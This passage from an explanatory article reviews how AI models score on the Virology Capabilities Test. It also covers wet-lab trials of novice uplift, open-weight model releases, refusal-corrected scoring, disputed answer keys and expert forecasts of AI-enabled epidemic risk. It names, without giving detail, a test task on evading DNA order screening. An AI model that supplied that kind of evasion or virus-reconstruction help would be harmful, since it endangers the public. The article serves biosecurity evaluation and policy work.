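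Many failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill therefore began with a wrong choice on a computer. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan also failed, so hands-on skill was probably still a serious obstacle.

Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate "could be as high as 41%". The 29 may have been more careful or capable than the others, in which case better advice would not have raised everyone to their level. Counting only the last attempt may also misclassify someone who chose correctly at first, failed in the laboratory and then switched to a wrong choice. The 41% describes only the AI group, so it does not measure how much AI helped compared with the internet. SecureBio again has a stake in the answer, since the reanalysis defends the importance of AI advice against a result that cast doubt on it.

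The finding also points to a gap in the VCT, which leaves out general molecular biology, including the choice of materials for DNA assembly. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result on a separate molecular biology test, where novices with AI scored 25.3% and experts 32.5%. It was the only one of the four tests with an expert baseline on which experts outscored novices with AI. A model can therefore do very well on virology troubleshooting and still mislead a novice at an earlier stage of the work.

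Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written requests. The 2025 trial is therefore a less reliable guide to current models, but better advice does not necessarily lead to better results in a laboratory. In November 2026 they still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published the same day as their reanalysis, tests how well AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine tasks, again without testing novices.

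Such trials are slow. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, wrote for the AI evaluation organization METR (2026) that the trial had cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. Companies released four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti proposes running a trial roughly every six months to check whether benchmark scores still correspond to what people can do.

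### Are novices the right people to watch?

Righetti also notes that the trial directly addressed only one kind of threat, a novice who uses AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons is a separate question, and it is harder to study because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. METR published Righetti's call to start piloting such studies now.

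There is a good case for paying more attention to trained people. They can describe a failed experiment properly and judge the reply, and sceptics say a novice can do neither. The VCT also fits their situation better, since its questions read like those a working virologist would ask. Virologists' own low scores suggest that many could use the help. According to its launch post, SecureBio asked some participants in the original study, and almost all expected large productivity gains from a model that matched their performance, although none was using one at the time. Two of the five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 also involved researchers rather than beginners.

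Novices still matter because there are so many of them that even a small improvement in their chances could add more capable people than a large improvement among a few thousand specialists. But the Active Site trial suggests that novices were still a long way from completing the work in 2025, whereas a trained person starts much closer. A high VCT score is therefore more worrying when the person using the model has laboratory experience, although neither 2026 study measured how much AI helps such a person.

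Turner's *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes a case that neither study tested, in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment and trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. Manual skill would then hardly matter, and the ability to plan on a computer would matter much more. Olvera replies that no legitimate automated laboratory would perform the most dangerous parts of the work, but acknowledges that this assumes proper regulation, which is not yet in place.

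## What did later AI models score, and what does the score still measure?

VCT scores were already rising quickly when the test became public. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9%, and the October 2024 version scored 33.6%. Chow reported that OpenAI's February 2025 preview of GPT-4.5 beat the older GPT-4o by almost 10 percentage points.

In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Lennart Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks, with ten runs per benchmark. The top score on the text-only VCT questions rose more than fourfold over that period, to about twice the expert virologists' score. The best model at the start of the period must therefore have scored at most about half as well as the experts.

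On some older benchmarks, including PubMedQA, scores had levelled off well below 100%. Justen took this as a sign that these tests could no longer distinguish good models from better ones, and that their answer keys contained errors. The same doubts now apply to the VCT, where scores had not yet levelled off in 2025.

### Scores since April 2025

The later scores for OpenAI's flagship models come from tests SecureBio ran before their release. The scores for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) and from Reflection AI. VCT-v2 is SecureBio's updated version of the test.

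| Model | Released or tested | Score | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | VCT, all |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | August 2025 | 40.7% | VCT, text only |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | VCT, all |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 58% | VCT and VCT-v2, all |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Second half of 2026 | 56.4% | VCT-v2, text only |
| Reflection AI Beam (open-weight) | Second half of 2026 | 52% | VCT-v2, text only |
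| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 61% | VCT and VCT-v2, all |

GPT-5.5 had the highest score of any model SecureBio had tested by April 2026. It also outscored every virologist on the questions that person had answered, which only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. Because both models outscored all the experts, the percentile comparison that made o3's result so striking can no longer measure further improvement.

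GPT-6.2 Astra is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at the top of SecureBio's chart. Its three-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is small. The four variants SecureBio tested differed only in their safeguards and scored from about 59% to 62%.

The open-weight scores matter because a developer cannot impose filters or identity checks on someone who runs their own copy of a model. In Meta's tests, gpt-oss-120b scored well above the other open models, which scored between 23.8% and 27.3%, not far above the expert baseline. Reflection AI later tested 13 open models on VCT-v2, and the top five scored above 50%. Ten of the 13 refused at most 35.9% of the hazardous prompts in BioTIER.

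Meta justified releasing its Code World Model, which scored 23.8%, by arguing that it added little risk because other open models did as well or better. Reflection AI made a similar case for releasing Beam. The argument is fair for any single release, but it puts no limit on how capable open models become, because each strong open model raises the level that the next one can reach without seeming to add any risk.

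### Has progress slowed?

The score rose by 16.9 points in the roughly 10 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and o3 (April 2025), or 1.7 points a month. It rose by about 17 points in the 19 months between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, or 0.9 points a month. On these figures, the pace fell by almost half.

The comparison is rough because it starts with an Anthropic model and ends with an OpenAI one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may not have been the best model of June 2024. If another model scored higher at the time, the early pace was slower than 1.7 points a month.

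SecureBio's recent scores are also refusal-corrected, meaning they measure accuracy only on the questions a model agreed to answer. This can inflate the score of a model that refuses many questions. For example, Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of SecureBio's molecular biology test and did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, which may have been easier. GPT-5.5 refused no VCT questions, so refusals did not inflate its 52.0% score.

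Other differences matter less. The expert baseline is 22.1% in the original results, 21.6% on SecureBio's current chart and 21.1% for the text-only part of VCT-v2. The new question set does not affect the calculation either, because GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the original questions too. SecureBio now runs all its tests with identical settings and publishes the scores on a dashboard, partly to detect when a test has stopped being informative.

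A model that already gets many questions right also has fewer points left to gain. The share of wrong answers fell from 73.1% to 56.2% in the first period and then to about 39% in the second. It fell by about 2.6% a month in the first period and 1.9% a month in the second, so the pace slowed by roughly a quarter.

The slowdown was sharpest in the year after o3, when the top score rose by only about 8 points, or 0.7 a month. The score then rose by about 9 points in the seven months after GPT-5.5, or 1.3 a month. Gains grew towards the end, when they should have shrunk if models were nearing a ceiling.

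The trend is less clear among open models. Two successive generations of Kimi both scored 50.5% on the text-only part of VCT-v2, and GLM-5.3 scored lower than GLM-5.2. With only 107 questions, a difference of a few points may mean little. Meta reported a margin of about 8 points either way for gpt-oss-120b's score on a similar number of questions.

Some of the slowdown could come from deliberate filtering of training data. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report that SecureBio gave AI companies lists of dangerous biological topics to filter out, and that developers used this work in several leading models. Such filtering might lower VCT scores a little, although the test leaves out the most hazardous material.

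### Disputed answers and shortcuts

In 2025, SecureBio noticed disagreements between models and the answer key. These disagreements matter more as scores rise, because a model that knows more than the virologists who set the answers could have correct answers marked wrong.

Even a small share of disputed statements could substantially lower the maximum score, because one is enough to make the answer to a whole question wrong. For 61% to be close to the maximum, more than a third of the questions would need a faulty answer, and SecureBio mentioned only a few. But if the experts were wrong about 7% of statements, and a perfect model disagreed with them each time, it would score 0.93⁷, or about 60%, on questions with seven statements.

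Nobody has shown that the error rate is that high, and reviewers checked every question. Recent gains also suggest that models still have room to improve. But even a small number of mistakes would put the real maximum well below 100%, so a future plateau at 70% or 80% would be poor evidence that models had stopped learning virology. A new group of virologists could help settle this by judging the questions on which leading models agree with each other but not with the official answer.

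A shortcut has the opposite effect, raising a score without the knowledge the test is meant to measure. For example, if the true statements on a multiple-choice test tend to be longer or more carefully worded than the false ones, a model can learn to pick them without understanding the experiment. SecureBio describes VCT-v2 as "more shortcut-resistant" than the original. The new version has 279 questions instead of 322, with 49 fewer that include images but six more that don't, so SecureBio did more than delete bad questions.

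GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions of the test, and GPT-6 Astra also scored about the same on both. Heavy reliance on shortcuts should have lowered their scores on the new version, so this is some evidence against it. However, SecureBio may have corrected faulty answers at the same time as it removed shortcuts. The corrections would raise scores and the removal of shortcuts would lower them, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The results also provide little evidence about weaker models, which might depend on shortcuts more.

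### AI against a team of virologists

Now that AI models have outscored every individual expert, a group of experts working together is a more demanding comparison. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match such a group and what that would mean. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% had worked in both fields.

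Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained some ability. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% in general and 1.5% in that scenario.

Most participants thought that AI would not reach this level until after 2030. After the survey, the institute worked with SecureBio to measure how well real teams did, and o3 had already matched the best one by April 2025. Those forecasts were off by at least five years, as AI reached this level either before the participants answered or soon after.

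These experts would not necessarily put the risk at 1.5% now. They were imagining a world in which AI had passed the test much sooner than they expected, and may have assumed that it would also be very capable in other ways. After learning the result, an expert could reasonably raise their estimate of the risk, or decide that the test was easier to pass than it had seemed. The wet-lab trial later gave some support to the second view, since novices gained little from models that had done well on the VCT.

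The experts were more hopeful about safeguards. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, they put the risk at 1.25%. They lowered that estimate to 0.4% if companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Protecting models included keeping the most capable ones closed, which looks less achievable now that open models score above 50%.

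The institute's summary does not give the best team's score. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told 80,000 Hours that the best human teams get "something like 40%". That fits the finding that o3, which scored 43.8%, matched them. But Moulange also put o3's score at "something like 45%", so he seems to have been giving round numbers from memory. The teams also may not have answered all the questions.

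If 40% is about right, a good team scores nearly twice as high as a typical virologist working alone. This supports SecureBio's view that knowledge in the field is spread across many people. It also makes o3's result look less impressive, because o3 scored only slightly higher than the best group. GPT-6.2 Astra would lead such a team by about 20 percentage points.

### Why SecureBio added other tests

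A higher VCT score still shows that a model answers difficult virology questions better. It is less clear how much a few more points would help someone using the model, since even o3 scored far above most specialists.

In a small study by Reflection AI, access to a high-scoring model was not enough for most participants to produce a usable laboratory plan. The company gave 20 people without a scientific background five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, using either Beam or another open model, Kimi K3. Both models had scored more than twice the expert baseline on the text-only part of VCT-v2, yet 17 of the 20 plans scored zero. The study had no group without AI, so it cannot measure uplift, and refusals by the models may have caused some of the failures.

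Mueller and Donoughe write that SecureBio wanted to find out whether a model expands people's ability to cause harm, rather than only asking "does the model know biology". It therefore built agentic tests, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task with many steps instead of answering one question. ABC-Bench covers designing DNA and programming a laboratory robot, and ABLE covers redesigning proteins with specialised AI tools.

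These tests reveal weaknesses that the VCT cannot. On ABLE, models used the protein tools well but applied their knowledge inconsistently over a long task. On ABC-Bench, according to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, models beat human experts most clearly on well-documented work that was mainly writing code, and were closer to the experts' level on work that required biological creativity.

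GPT-6.2 Astra also made less progress overall than its VCT score alone would suggest. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, it improved slightly on the VCT and on a test about dangerous human pathogens, but did worse on molecular biology and on highly specialised knowledge. Its score on a task about evading the screening of DNA orders fell from 72.8% to 69.8%. SecureBio concluded that the model brought "mixed changes" and no distinct step change in biological ability.

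OpenAI has begun to use tests that avoid the problem of disputed expert answers. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one called Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI checks the predictions against 21 unpublished laboratory results from seven academics, which is a very small set.

In another new test, the model runs several weeks of laboratory work in a simulation, including operating the instruments and recovering from mistakes. This is closer to the case in which an automated laboratory does the physical work instead of a novice. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for a worrying score on this test.
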